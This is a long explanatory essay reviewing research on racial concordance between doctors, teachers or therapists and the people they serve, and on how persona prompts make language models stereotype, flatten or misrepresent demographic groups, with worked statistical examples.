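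The paper's best-known number is a projection that Black doctors could reduce the gap in cardiovascular deaths between Black and White men by 19 percent. Alsan and colleagues calculated it by combining the increase in screening with published simulations in which everyone with a bad result gets the recommended treatment and sticks to it. They did not follow the men's health, and these tests, like mammograms, prevent deaths only if treatment follows.

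Research on other patients has been less conclusive. The 2026 systematic review *Exploring the role of racial/ethnic patient–physician concordance in optimizing health* found the most consistent benefits for Black patients in communication, trust and satisfaction, and less consistent ones in clinical outcomes. Much of this evidence is observational, so patients who choose a Black doctor may differ from those who don't. The Oakland study avoided this problem by assigning doctors at random.

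### A disputed result about newborns

*Physician-patient racial concordance and disparities in birthing mortality for newborns* (Greenwood, Hardeman and colleagues, 2020) examines births in Florida hospitals. White babies died in hospital at a rate of 0.3 percent whatever the race of their doctor. Black babies died at a rate of 0.9 percent under White doctors and 0.4 percent under Black doctors. A newborn can't trust or talk to a doctor, so if matching saves babies' lives, the reason has to be what the doctor does or how the doctor deals with the parents.

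Greenwood and colleagues concluded that having a Black doctor halved the excess mortality of Black newborns. They found a larger difference in complicated cases and in hospitals that delivered more Black babies, but no such effect for mothers. The University of Minnesota announced that a reduction of this size would prevent about 1,400 deaths a year nationally. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson referred to the study in her dissent from the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on race in university admissions.

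Nobody had assigned the babies to doctors at random, so Greenwood and colleagues adjusted for other differences, including which of the 65 most common diagnoses each baby had. Together, the adjustments reduced the estimated benefit from 0.49 to 0.13 percentage points. Borjas and VerBruggen (2024), in *Physician–patient racial concordance and newborn mortality*, obtained the same data and reproduced both numbers almost exactly. They found that the 65 diagnoses left out birth weights below 1,500 grams, because hospitals record these under 30 separate codes, each too rare to make the list. In 2007, babies this small made up 3.3 percent of Black newborns in the United States but 81 percent of Black neonatal deaths.

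The omission would not matter if Black and White doctors cared for equally fragile babies, but they didn't. Among Black newborns, 3.4 percent of those under White doctors had a very low birth weight, compared with 1.4 percent of those under Black doctors. Borjas and VerBruggen express the resulting error approximately as

γ × (ρ_B − ρ_W)

Here γ is the extra risk of death that comes with a very low birth weight, about 18 percentage points. The ρ terms measure how much more common such weights are among Black babies than among White babies, and they equal 0.002 under Black doctors (ρ_B) and 0.023 under White doctors (ρ_W). The error is therefore 18 × (0.002 − 0.023), or about −0.38 points, which is most of the original gap of 0.49.

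When Borjas and VerBruggen added very low birth weight to a model that also accounted for the hospital and the individual doctor, the estimated benefit fell to 0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.04. A doctor who takes over after the birth can't change the birth weight, so adjusting for it shouldn't hide the benefit of that doctor's care. Adjusting for infections caught in hospital could hide some of the benefit, because good care prevents some of those infections.

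A benefit of up to about 0.1 percentage points would still fit the data, and that would be meaningful when about 0.8 percent of Black newborns die. But the study no longer provides good evidence of one, so it can't support the claim that doctors make better treatment decisions for patients of their own race.

### Black pupils and Black teachers

Teachers spend a year with the same children, so matching has more time to have an effect than it does in a single clinic visit. Project STAR, a class-size experiment that began in Tennessee in 1986, randomly assigned pupils and teachers to classes within each school, so chance also determined which pupils had a Black teacher. *The Long-Run Impacts of Same-Race Teachers* (Gershenson, Hart and colleagues, 2022) uses this random assignment to compare Black pupils who had at least one Black teacher between kindergarten and third grade with Black schoolmates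 who had none.

Some children changed classes or left their school after the first year, and their families' reasons could distort a simple comparison. Gershenson and colleagues therefore calculated how many Black teachers each child would have had if they had stayed in their original school and class type. They based their estimates only on the differences in exposure to Black teachers that this number predicted.

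Black pupils with a Black teacher were 6 percentage points more likely to enrol in college, from a base of 31 percent. Nearly all of the increase was in two-year colleges. The estimated effect on completing a degree was close to zero, but degree records were incomplete and few pupils earned degrees, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Gershenson and colleagues point to research in which even a few community college courses raised earnings by more than the courses cost.

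The headline result, a 9-point rise in high school graduation, is less certain because graduation records are missing for about 63 percent of the Black pupils. The effect is about 8 points if none of the pupils without records graduated, and about 1 point if all of them did. The college figures don't have this gap, and Gershenson and colleagues found similar long-run benefits in newer and larger data from North Carolina, although without random assignment.

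Black teachers had no significant long-run effect on White pupils, so they were probably not just better teachers in general. They may have been better at teaching Black children, perhaps because they read the children's behaviour correctly or knew their parents. They may also have expected more of Black pupils. Gershenson and colleagues cite research that found White teachers were more optimistic about White pupils' prospects than about Black pupils', and that such expectations were partly self-fulfilling.

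The remaining explanation is that the teachers were role models. An earlier version of the study by Gershenson and colleagues formally defines a role-model effect as providing information. A child who has rarely met a Black graduate may conclude that college is not open to her, and a Black teacher is evidence that it is. In North Carolina, Black male teachers had stronger effects on Black boys, and Black female teachers on Black girls. This fits the role-model account, since a child learns more from the success of someone who resembles her in several ways. Easier communication between people of the same gender could also explain the pattern, and Gershenson and colleagues call role models only one potential channel.

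### Therapists and their clients

Therapy is mostly talking, so if matching works by improving communication, it should work well there. The meta-analysis *Racial/Ethnic Matching of Clients and Therapists in Mental Health Services* (Cabral and Smith, 2011) separates three things that are easy to confuse. It reports each result as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

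People fairly strongly preferred a therapist of their own race or ethnicity (d = 0.63, from 52 studies). They also saw matched therapists somewhat more favourably (d = 0.32, from 81 studies). But matched clients had almost the same treatment outcomes as unmatched clients (d = 0.09, from 53 studies). The average matched client did better than about 54 percent of unmatched clients, where 50 percent would mean no effect. The effects varied widely between studies and were larger for African Americans.

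In Oakland, matching changed behaviour but not satisfaction, while in therapy it changed people's opinions of the therapist much more than their recovery. The difference may come from the task. The Oakland doctors had a single visit to persuade a man to accept a test, and a little more trust could decide whether he agreed. A therapist has many sessions to earn a client's trust, and recovery depends on much else.

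Matching may still affect whether people get treatment. *The Components of Cultural Match in Psychotherapy* (Ibaraki and Hall, 2014) reports that ethnic minority clients use more treatment and drop out less often when their therapist shares their background. The chatbot equivalent would be a persona that gets a wary user to start and continue a conversation, even if its advice is no better than any other assistant's.

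A therapist can also understand a client's culture without sharing it. *A meta-analysis of multicultural competencies and psychotherapy process and outcome* compared clients' ratings of this skill with the course and results of their therapy. The correlation was 0.67 in published studies but only 0.28 in unpublished dissertations, so journals were probably more likely to publish strong results. Clients who like their therapist may also rate everything highly, and the meta-analysis recommends ratings by outside observers. Cultural competence may well matter more than a match, but these correlations can't establish that.

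### What a machine could copy

Knowledge is the easiest part of matching to copy, and a language model doesn't need a persona to copy it. Gershenson and colleagues argue that if Black teachers succeed because of particular methods and attitudes, other teachers might be able to adopt them. *Overcoming the Impact of Students for Fair Admission v Harvard*, an article about the health care workforce, similarly argues for finding out why matching works, so that the whole workforce could learn the useful parts. It also concedes that research on the reasons is inconclusive.

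Decisions can also be made fairer without matching people by identity. Gershenson and colleagues describe a large school district that stopped relying on referrals to find gifted children and tested every pupil instead. The number of poor and minority children who qualified rose significantly. A developer can likewise test whether an assistant recommends mammograms equally often to Black and White women with the same risk, and correct it if it doesn't.

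Communication is harder to copy because nobody knows exactly what the Oakland doctors did. Alsan and colleagues gave them no script, since a script might have made them seem less genuine, and the doctors' notes record only fragments of the conversations. If Black doctors used clearer examples or took rumours about the flu shot more seriously, a model could learn to do so too. But the patients may have responded more to the speaker than to the words. If Black doctors had simply explained things better, one might expect a larger effect among men with less education, but the effect was no larger for them. Alsan and colleagues take this as a sign that both the information and the connection between doctor and patient matter.

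If they are right, a persona might benefit from its claimed identity even when it says the same things as any other assistant. However, the Oakland patients met a real Black doctor, who was licensed and had come in on a Saturday to see them. Experiments with matched virtual clinicians can test whether users respond similarly to a simulated identity.

A role model has to be a real person. A Black teacher shows a Black child that someone like her can finish college and get a professional job, because the teacher has done both. A persona with an invented degree can't show her this, however convincing it is. An assistant could still tell her about Black graduates from her own town or help her contact one.

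## How a persona turns into a caricature

Suppose a developer tells a model "You are a Black woman", hoping that a shared identity will put a wary user at ease. The instruction makes the model more likely to use words it associates with Black women. Those words then become part of the context and make related words more likely, so a five-word label can set the theme of a whole reply. For instance, once the model has written "my ancestors", it is more likely to write "strength".

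### Finding the words a label adds

*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) measured this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The study covered 15 groups, combining five races or ethnicities with three genders (man, woman and nonbinary). Each model wrote 90 descriptions per group, 15 for each of six prompts, for a total of 2,700 across both models.

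Linguists call a category "marked" when speakers add something to name it, such as the "s" in English plurals. Similarly, American writers often mention that someone is Black but seldom that someone is White. Cheng and colleagues therefore treated "White" and "man" as the unmarked defaults and looked for words that set the other groups apart from them.

Simple ratios are a poor way to find such words. A word that occurs three times in one set of texts and never in the other has an infinite ratio, yet three occurrences may be luck. The log-odds statistic corrects for this by adding each word's count in a background collection to both sides. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, use the same statistic and give a formula equivalent to

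z = [ln((a + p) / (A − a + P − p)) − ln((b + p) / (B − b + P − p))] / √(1/(a + p) + 1/(b + p))

Here a and b are the word's counts in the marked and unmarked texts, and p is its count in the background. Each capital letter is the total number of words in the corresponding collection. In the three invented examples that follow, every collection contains 10,000 words.

| Word | Marked texts (a) | Unmarked texts (b) | Background (p) | z |
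|---|---|---|---|---|
| resilience | 30 | 2 | 10 | 3.66 |
| lighthouse | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.24 |
| work | 100 | 90 | 95 | 0.52 |

For "resilience", the top of the fraction is ln(40/19,960) − ln(12/19,988), or about 1.21, and the bottom is √(1/40 + 1/12), or about 0.33. The fraction is therefore above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, so "resilience" counts as a marked word, but "lighthouse" and "work" don't. For a combined group such as Black women, a word had to pass the threshold twice, once against the White personas and once against the male ones. When thousands of words are tested, some will pass by chance, so a theme that runs through a list is better evidence than any single word.

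Cheng and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognize descriptions of a group by their vocabulary, after removing pronouns and explicit mentions of race or gender. The classifiers were 96 percent accurate on GPT-4's texts and 92 percent on GPT-3.5's. How impressive that is depends on each group's share of the test set. If the task was to pick out one group among 15 of equal size, a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 93 percent of the time. The word lists are more informative, and two other statistical methods produced largely overlapping lists.

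### Why praise can stereotype

GPT-4's marked words for Black women included "strength", "resilience" and "beautiful". For Asian women, they included "petite" and "delicate", and for Latina women, "vibrant" and "curves". None of the top words was negative, and a filter for insults would have passed nearly all the descriptions. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the descriptions averaged 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5.

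Cheng and colleagues argue that such praise is still stereotyping, because the models gave it selectively. In GPT-3.5's texts, "independent" was a marked word only for women. People usually mention a quality when it seems notable, so singling out women as independent suggests that women generally are not. The researchers suspect that some of these words came from OpenAI's attempts to reduce bias, though the company had not published its methods.

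The theme of resilience can do more concrete harm. Cheng and colleagues cite research that links the "Strong Black Woman" ideal to psychological distress and poor health, because someone who is expected to cope gets less help. In a conversation about breast cancer screening, an assistant that keeps praising a woman's strength might encourage her to put up with a symptom. No one tested this in these studies, but it is plausible.

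People stereotype too, so *Marked Personas* compared the models with Black and White Americans who had answered the same kind of prompt in an earlier study. The models used more words from a published list of racial stereotypes than the people did, but only the flattering ones, such as "tall" and "athletic". Oddly, GPT-3.5's White personas contained more of the list's stereotypes of Black people than its Black personas did. Counting words from a fixed list doesn't show whether "tall" is a cliché or just a description, which is a reason to compare whole vocabularies instead.

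### Two conditions for a caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) adopts a definition from the study of drawn caricatures, which exaggerate the features that make a person recognizable. To count as a caricature, a persona's text must be recognizably different from the default (individuation) and overstate what makes it different (exaggeration). A distinctive vocabulary alone is therefore not enough.

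Individuation is how accurately a trained classifier can tell a persona's comments from those of a generic person. GPT-4 wrote 100 comments on a topic as the persona and 100 as simply "a person". Since the sets were the same size, guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Every persona scored above that on average, and above 0.95 in an interview format.

Exaggeration depends on whether a comment is more about the topic or more about the identity. The researchers collected the words typical of the persona when it had no topic, and the words typical of the topic when there was no persona. The line between the averages of these two sets forms an axis in the space of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). They then calculated how closely each text aligned with the axis and rescaled the result:

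exaggeration = (s − t) / (i − t)

In this formula, s is the score of the persona's comments on the topic, t is the score of a default person's comments, and i is the score of what the persona writes when given no topic. If t is −0.2, i is 0.3 and s is 0.1, exaggeration is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. A value of 0 means that the persona discusses computers as a default person would, and a value of 1 means that it talks about itself as it does when given no topic. GPT-4 came close to 1 as a nonbinary person commenting on computers and electronics, when it wrote mainly about identity.

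In simulated forum posts, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. Broad topics produced more exaggeration than specific ones, and "Health" scored highest. When Cheng and colleagues narrowed the health topic in five steps, exaggeration fell. An assistant that answers "Should I have a mammogram at 42?" should therefore produce less caricature than one that discusses women's health in general.

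A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. The "woman" persona scored low, yet when the model was given that persona and no topic, it wrote about being pleased with a new vacuum cleaner. The measure detects when a persona's identity displaces the topic, so it can miss a stereotype that stays on topic.

### Imitations by outsiders

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, asked whose version of an identity models reproduce. They collected answers from 3,200 people across 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. The researchers compared both sets of answers with those of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna, run in July and August 2023. They define misportrayal as a model giving answers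 that are more like the outsiders' imitations than the members' own answers.

One question asked what it is like to have the identity in American society today. Six measures of similarity and four models gave 24 comparisons for each group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. When asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 said it could not fully see the images of crowds at the border, which is how a sighted person might imagine that blindness shapes someone's politics.

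Some personas probably sound like an outsider's imitation because online text rarely states its author's identity. When a text contains the words "a blind person", someone who isn't blind may well have written it. The same reasoning explains the result for White people, who seldom write about being White. Black personas did not show the pattern as consistently, so this study gives no strong reason to expect that a Black woman persona would sound like an outsider's imitation. The study also found no misportrayal when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to rephrase it positively.

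Flattening was much more widespread. On every question, all four models gave less varied answers than people did by nearly every measure. Across 100 answers to the same question, the GPT models tended to cover only three of the five possible positions. When answering as a nonbinary person, the models often wrote complaints about others ignoring their pronouns. Real nonbinary participants described more complicated situations, such as using both "he" and "they".

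Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson blame the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting the most likely text. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model scores best on that objective when its probabilities match the real spread of the text, including rare opinions. Post-training may matter more, and the researchers suspect it in the GPT models. Whatever the cause, a user hears much the same portrayal of a Black woman in every conversation.

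### What a different prompt can fix

If the label is the problem, a developer could signal the identity with a name instead. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson replaced "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, because texts appear with their authors' names more often than with racial labels. This usually moved the answers closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way, and it helped less with White personas. They also tried to restore variety by raising the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 produced nonsense and was still less varied than people on every measure except the number of unusual words.

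Lutz and colleagues tested such changes more systematically, using nine types of prompt on five open models. The results were worst for nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas, whose self-descriptions had more marked words and less variety. The models also switched to another language in up to 10.5 percent of texts for Hispanic personas, compared with at most 0.8 percent for other groups, although every prompt was in English.

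Names and the interview format, in which the persona states its race and gender in answer to questions, each reduced the number of marked words in all five models and made the counts more similar across groups. For self-descriptions by Llama 3.3 70B, the regression in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* predicts a standard deviation between groups of 14.3 marked words when the prompt uses a direct label and a direct instruction. This falls to 8.4 if a name replaces the label and to 9.0 if an interview replaces the instruction. Using a larger model didn't help, since the smallest, OLMo 2 7B, stereotyped least.

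A name may reduce stereotypes partly because it gives the model less information about the group. Some surnames that are common among Black Americans led the models to describe a resident of France, such as a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" from Paris, and such a description won't contain clichés about Black Americans. Survey answers from OLMo 2 7B also suggest this. With an explicit label, the interview format reduced the average distance from real groups' opinions from 0.14 to 0.12, but with a name, the distance stayed at 0.14 in every format. The interview format therefore seems the better remedy, because it removed clichés without losing the group's views. These results come from self-descriptions and survey answers, and nobody has shown that an assistant's advice improves in the same way.

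### From voice to verdict

Labels can also change how a model reasons about someone else's words. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) had three newer models (GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B) classify 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech. The models took on 21 different personas and explained their reasoning in character.

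One post said that white South Africans manage to "look corporate" in swimming costumes. Human annotators had labelled it hate speech. GPT-OSS applied the same label when using a persona with higher education, and its explanation discussed power dynamics and protected groups. With a persona that had no formal education, it wrote "I ain't never been to school much" and labelled the post offensive. It also labelled the post offensive with a left-wing persona, but normal with a right-wing one.

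The style changed systematically with the persona's education. On a standard readability scale, where higher numbers mean easier text, Mistral's reasoning averaged 86.5 for personas without formal education and 28.3 for those with higher education. The other two models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. The prompt contained no instruction to use "ain't", and exaggerated dialect is a common fault of personas, although people with little schooling may well write more simply on average.

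The verdicts changed much less than this example suggests. Yang and colleagues measured agreement between personas with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. GPT-OSS's education personas reached 0.85, so they usually gave a post the same label. Race personas reached 0.84 in GPT-OSS and 0.83 in Mistral, but only 0.64 in Qwen. Political personas disagreed most, with values of 0.81, 0.57 and 0.52 in the three models. All three models tended to judge posts more harshly than the annotators had, whichever persona they used. A racial label can therefore change how an assistant sounds without changing most of its decisions, but these alpha values don't show whether those decisions match the real group's.

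### Real differences and exaggerated ones

A defender of personas can reply that groups differ. Black women have a higher death rate from breast cancer, Hispanic families talk about their grandmothers, and a persona that ignored all this would be bland and possibly less useful. Wang and colleagues, who studied race-coded AI companions in *Stereotypically Yours*, partly agree, warning that a companion that behaves the same whatever its assigned race may default to the dominant culture. CoMPosT also treats differences between personas as acceptable in themselves.

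Stereotypes often begin with a real difference. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of red hair among people of Irish descent. Only about 10 percent of them have it, compared with fewer than 2 percent of people worldwide, so the trait is distinctive without being typical. Someone who pictures the Irish as redheads has mistaken a distinctive trait for a typical one. The search for marked words has the same limitation, since a word can set a group apart even if most of its members would never use it.

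Jeoung and colleagues measure exaggeration of this kind by asking models to place the US political parties on survey scales, and comparing the results with the answers of real Democrats and Republicans. For the group with the higher average, they write

predicted average = (1 + γ) × own group's average − γ × other group's average

A γ of 0 means the prediction is accurate, and a positive γ means the model has exaggerated a real difference. Suppose Republicans average 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats average 3. People who guessed the parties' positions had a mean γ of 0.44, which would put Republicans at about 5.9. GPT-4's mean γ was 0.89, which would put them at about 6.8, close to the maximum of 7. On average, all six models exaggerated more than people did, although the values varied widely between topics. Warning the models about the error or asking them for reasons reduced a related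 measure of exaggeration in most of them.

A model can reproduce people's average answer but misrepresent how much their answers vary. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, therefore calculated how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains. This share, η², is the variation between groups divided by the total variation. Their stereotyping index is the model's η² minus that of real people. In a large US survey, political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, but among simulated respondents they explained 60 to 69 percent. For confidence in banks, the share was 1.5 percent among real people and as much as 67 percent among simulated ones. The more capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did no better than the small ones.

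Flattening, which reduces the variation within groups, could produce such numbers by itself. If the variation is 1 unit between groups and 9 within them, group membership explains 10 percent of the total. If a model keeps the variation between groups at 1 but reduces the variation within them to 0.5, group membership explains 67 percent. Chen and colleagues found that the models also made the gaps between groups two to four times as large, so they were exaggerating as well as flattening. A developer who sees a high index should check which problem is responsible, because making the group averages less extreme won't restore the variation within groups.

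Other evidence suggests that a label can have almost no effect on opinions. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that replacing a persona's entire demographic identity moved a model's survey answers by less than 2 percent of their error, and not reliably towards the real group's answers. It also found that racial attributes had the weakest effect. These findings are easier to reconcile with the other results if one separates opinions from self-presentation. Political labels produced the most striking distortions in Chen and colleagues' survey and the most disagreement in Yang and colleagues' classifications. Race and nonbinary gender have their clearest effects when a model describes itself.

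Lutz and colleagues think a model should not distinguish groups by race or gender at all when it writes self-descriptions. That may be slightly too strict, but real people come close to meeting that standard. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared 1,512 personas from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 with self-descriptions by 126 Americans. The marked words for Hispanic personas included "abuela" and "salsa", while those for Hispanic participants included "technical", "science" and "lord". When the prompt gave only a race, Asian personas scored 1.11 on a measure of semantic variety and White personas scored 1.68. Asian and White participants scored 1.86 and 1.92, so the models created a difference in variety that hardly existed among people.

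The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models' prompts specified a race, while the participants were only asked to describe themselves. Someone reminded that she is Hispanic might mention her grandmother too. But the models' responses repeatedly referred to race even when the prompt also gave an occupation, age and relationship status, which suggests that the reminder explains only part of the gap.

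A developer needs answers to the same question from real members of the group before calling a difference accurate. The persona should differ from other personas in the same direction, and by about as much, as real members differ from other groups. Its repeated answers should also vary about as much as real members' answers do. Without such data, a difference can look suspicious without being proven inaccurate. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, for example, Asian male personas scored as more submissive than White ones on a psychological questionnaire in all three models tested. This fits an old stereotype, but the audit compares personas only with each other.

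The difference should also matter to the question, as race does when the question is about the risk of dying from breast cancer but not when it is about a clinic's opening hours. Current models are poor at making this distinction. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tested models that hear a user's voice and found that the ones that stereotyped less by gender also adapted less when the task called for it. Explicitly stating the user's demographics increased both useful adaptation and stereotyping. The study looked at the user's identity rather than a persona's, but personas pose the same difficulty. A developer can easily check whether a persona has become a caricature by asking the assistant when the clinic opens and seeing whether the reply mentions something irrelevant, such as resilience.

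## Whether a persona makes a model judge as the group judges

Suppose the 42-year-old woman pastes a message from her clinic into the chat and asks whether it is rude. No medical guideline answers this, and reasonable people may disagree. A developer might hope that the instruction "You are a Black woman" would make the model read the message as other Black women would. Researchers test this by comparing a model's ratings with those of people in the group.

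### Early hopes and an early check

Experiments with GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, supported the idea that a persona could reproduce a group's views. Political scientists turned the answers of American survey respondents into short first-person backstories, and GPT-3 continued each one. In one task, it listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, as the respondents had done. People who read the lists without knowing their source guessed that a human had written about 61 percent of GPT-3's lists, and about the same share of the respondents' lists.

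The political scientists concluded that a model contains many biases and that a suitable backstory selects among them. They called a model's ability to reproduce the patterns of real groups "algorithmic fidelity", and warned that researchers must check it for each topic and group. Their evidence came from American politics. The backstories could include a person's party and ideology, which are much better guides to political views than race or gender alone.

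*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with 60 American demographic groups on 1,498 questions from Pew Research surveys. The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates and people with low incomes. OpenAI's models with further training on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the base model davinci scored 0.772 for very conservative people and 0.768 for very liberal ones. The later text-davinci-003 scored lower for both groups (0.661 and 0.711), partly because it typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one answer.

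Santurkar and colleagues then told the models to answer as members of 22 groups. They tried three ways of stating the identity and counted the most successful one for each question. Even so, most models improved only modestly, and usually by a similar factor for every group. The groups that a model had initially matched poorly were still behind. The shared improvement also suggests that the persona may be correcting a general fault in the model's answers without adding much about the group.

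### Scoring one Reddit comment

The most detailed test of ratings comes from Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. They had 23 open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, rate how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were and how intimate tweets were. They compared these ratings with 43,402 judgments of 7,210 texts by 971 people of known gender, age, race and education.

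The persona was a line at the start of the prompt, such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White." Each model then had to choose one of five answers, from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". The researchers recorded the probability of every answer, which gave them a full distribution to compare with the group's. They measured the gap with the earth mover's distance, another name for the Wasserstein distance that Lutz and colleagues used:

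distance = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

P₁ is the model's probability for the first answer, P₂ is its probability for the first two together, and so on. The Q terms are the same running totals for the human group. The largest possible distance on a five-point scale is 4, so the similarity score, which Occhipinti and colleagues took from the earlier work on opinions, is

s = 1 − distance / 4

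The effect of a persona is the score with the persona minus the score without it, both against the same group's ratings:

Δs = s(with persona) − s(without persona)

A positive Δs means that the persona brought the model closer to the group.

One of their examples is a profane comment whose writer hopes certain laws will end and attacks old men who tell women what to do with their bodies. The table shows how four men, four women and Llama 70B rated it.

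| | Not at all offensive | 2 | 3 | 4 | Very offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Model, no persona | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Model as a man | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Model as a woman | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

For the men, the running totals are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1. Without a persona, the model's are 0, 0.07, 0.47 and 0.99. The differences are 0, 0.43, 0.53 and 0.01, which add up to a distance of 0.97. The same steps give the other scores.

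| | Distance without persona | Distance with persona | s without | s with | Δs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.7575 | 0.9125 | +0.155 |
| Women | 1.45 | 1.30 | 0.6375 | 0.675 | +0.0375 |

Both personas improved the model's score, but the male one improved it about four times as much. The result for women also depends on the measure. If the five answers count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, both the men and the women gave an average rating of 0.375. The model's average was about 0.62 without a persona and 0.05 with the female persona, so that persona moved its average further from the women's even though it improved the score. The men and women also had the same average despite answering differently, since the men agreed on the middle of the scale while the women split between its ends.

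A single comment is weak evidence because one person's rating can change the score so much. If the woman who found the comment very offensive had found it harmless, the female persona would have scored 0.92. The findings are therefore based on averages over thousands of texts.

### Which personas helped

Without a persona, the models matched White raters better than Black raters. The average gap in s was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. Multiplying by 4 converts these gaps to distances, so the instruction-tuned gap is like moving 19 percent of the probability one step further from the group's answers. When the researchers averaged the three tasks, every model was also closest to college-educated people. The gap in s between men and women was less than 0.01.

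Some of the racial gap comes from how the score works. When several people from a group rate a text, their answers usually cover more of the scale than one person's answer, so they are easier to match. Many texts had only one Black or Asian rater. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with one randomly chosen rater per group for each text. The gaps shrank, and some reversed in base models, but every instruction-tuned model still matched White raters better. The closer match with college-educated raters was less stable. On offensiveness, nine of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to people with a high school education or less.

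Adding a persona improved 10 of the 11 base models, with an average Δs of +0.014. These models spread their probability widely, which can raise the score by itself, so the researchers also checked how often a model's most likely answer was the group's most common one. That measure improved more, by 0.032. On average, personas helped base models match every group.

Among the instruction-tuned models, personas helped five, made almost no difference to two and hurt five. The average effect was close to zero, but White and male personas brought the models slightly closer to the real raters, while Black, Asian and female personas moved them further away. Black personas had the largest loss of any single attribute (Δs = −0.033, 95% confidence interval −0.048 to −0.020).

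Most of the harm was in judgments of offensiveness, where Δs was −0.074 for Black personas and −0.035 for both Asian and female ones. For Black women it was −0.087, the largest effect in the study, which is like moving another 35 percent of the model's probability one step away from Black women's real answers. On intimacy, only the Black persona had a reliable negative effect (−0.018), and on politeness no minority persona did harm.

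The title of the paper's section on these results contrasts majority groups with minority groups, which fits the results for race better than those for education. Accuracy also fell with personas that had a graduate degree, and rose somewhat with those that had a high school education. Larger models matched people more closely overall, but model size had almost no correlation with how much a persona helped (r = 0.016).

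Lutz and colleagues found that the interview format reduced clichés in self-descriptions, but it made these ratings worse. In instruction-tuned models, Δs fell by another 0.020 on average and became negative for all 16 groups. A developer who chooses this format to make a persona sound less stereotyped could therefore make it judge less like the group.

### Why the ratings moved away from the group

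Occhipinti and colleagues measured how much each persona shifted the average offensiveness rating, then compared that shift with the real group's difference from the average of all raters. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored comments 0.052 higher than average, while the Black persona raised the ratings of instruction-tuned models by 0.080, about 1.5 times as much. Women differed from the average by only 0.003, yet the female persona raised ratings by 0.039, which portrayed women as more easily offended than the women in the data were.

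Exaggeration can't fully explain why the Black persona did harm. A rise of 0.080 would have brought a model closer to the Black raters if it had started at the average of all raters, moving it from 0.052 below them to 0.028 above. The starting point also matters, because instruction-tuned models already rated offensiveness high enough that raising their ratings further tended to move them away from people's. Across models and personas, the more a persona raised these ratings, the more accuracy the model lost (r = −0.93).

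The opposite happened with politeness. Without a persona, the models rated emails 0.38 on average, while people rated them 0.58. Most personas raised the models' ratings, which improved the match, but only five of the 11 moved them in the direction the group really differed. A persona may therefore improve the match without adding any useful information about the group. A developer could get the same benefit by correcting the model's low ratings for everyone.

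The published averages make it possible to roughly separate the two effects. Subtracting the shift for the White persona from the shift for the Black persona removes any shift common to both and leaves the distinction the models make between Black and White raters.

| Black rating minus White rating | Real raters | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
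| Politeness | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Intimacy | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |

Base models came very close to the real difference between Black and White raters on offensiveness, while instruction-tuned models exaggerated it by half. Both kinds reversed the difference on politeness, with Black personas rating emails as less polite than White personas did. On intimacy, the instruction-tuned models matched the real difference almost exactly, yet the Black persona still lowered their score. Models seem to have learned something about how the two groups differ, but a developer can't tell from one task whether a persona will be accurate on another.

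These differences are also small in any single conversation. One step on the five-point scale is 0.25, so the excess in offensiveness for Black personas over White ones is about a seventh of a step. Few users would notice that, but it would matter more in a system that automatically judges millions of comments, where a small shift changes many decisions near the threshold.

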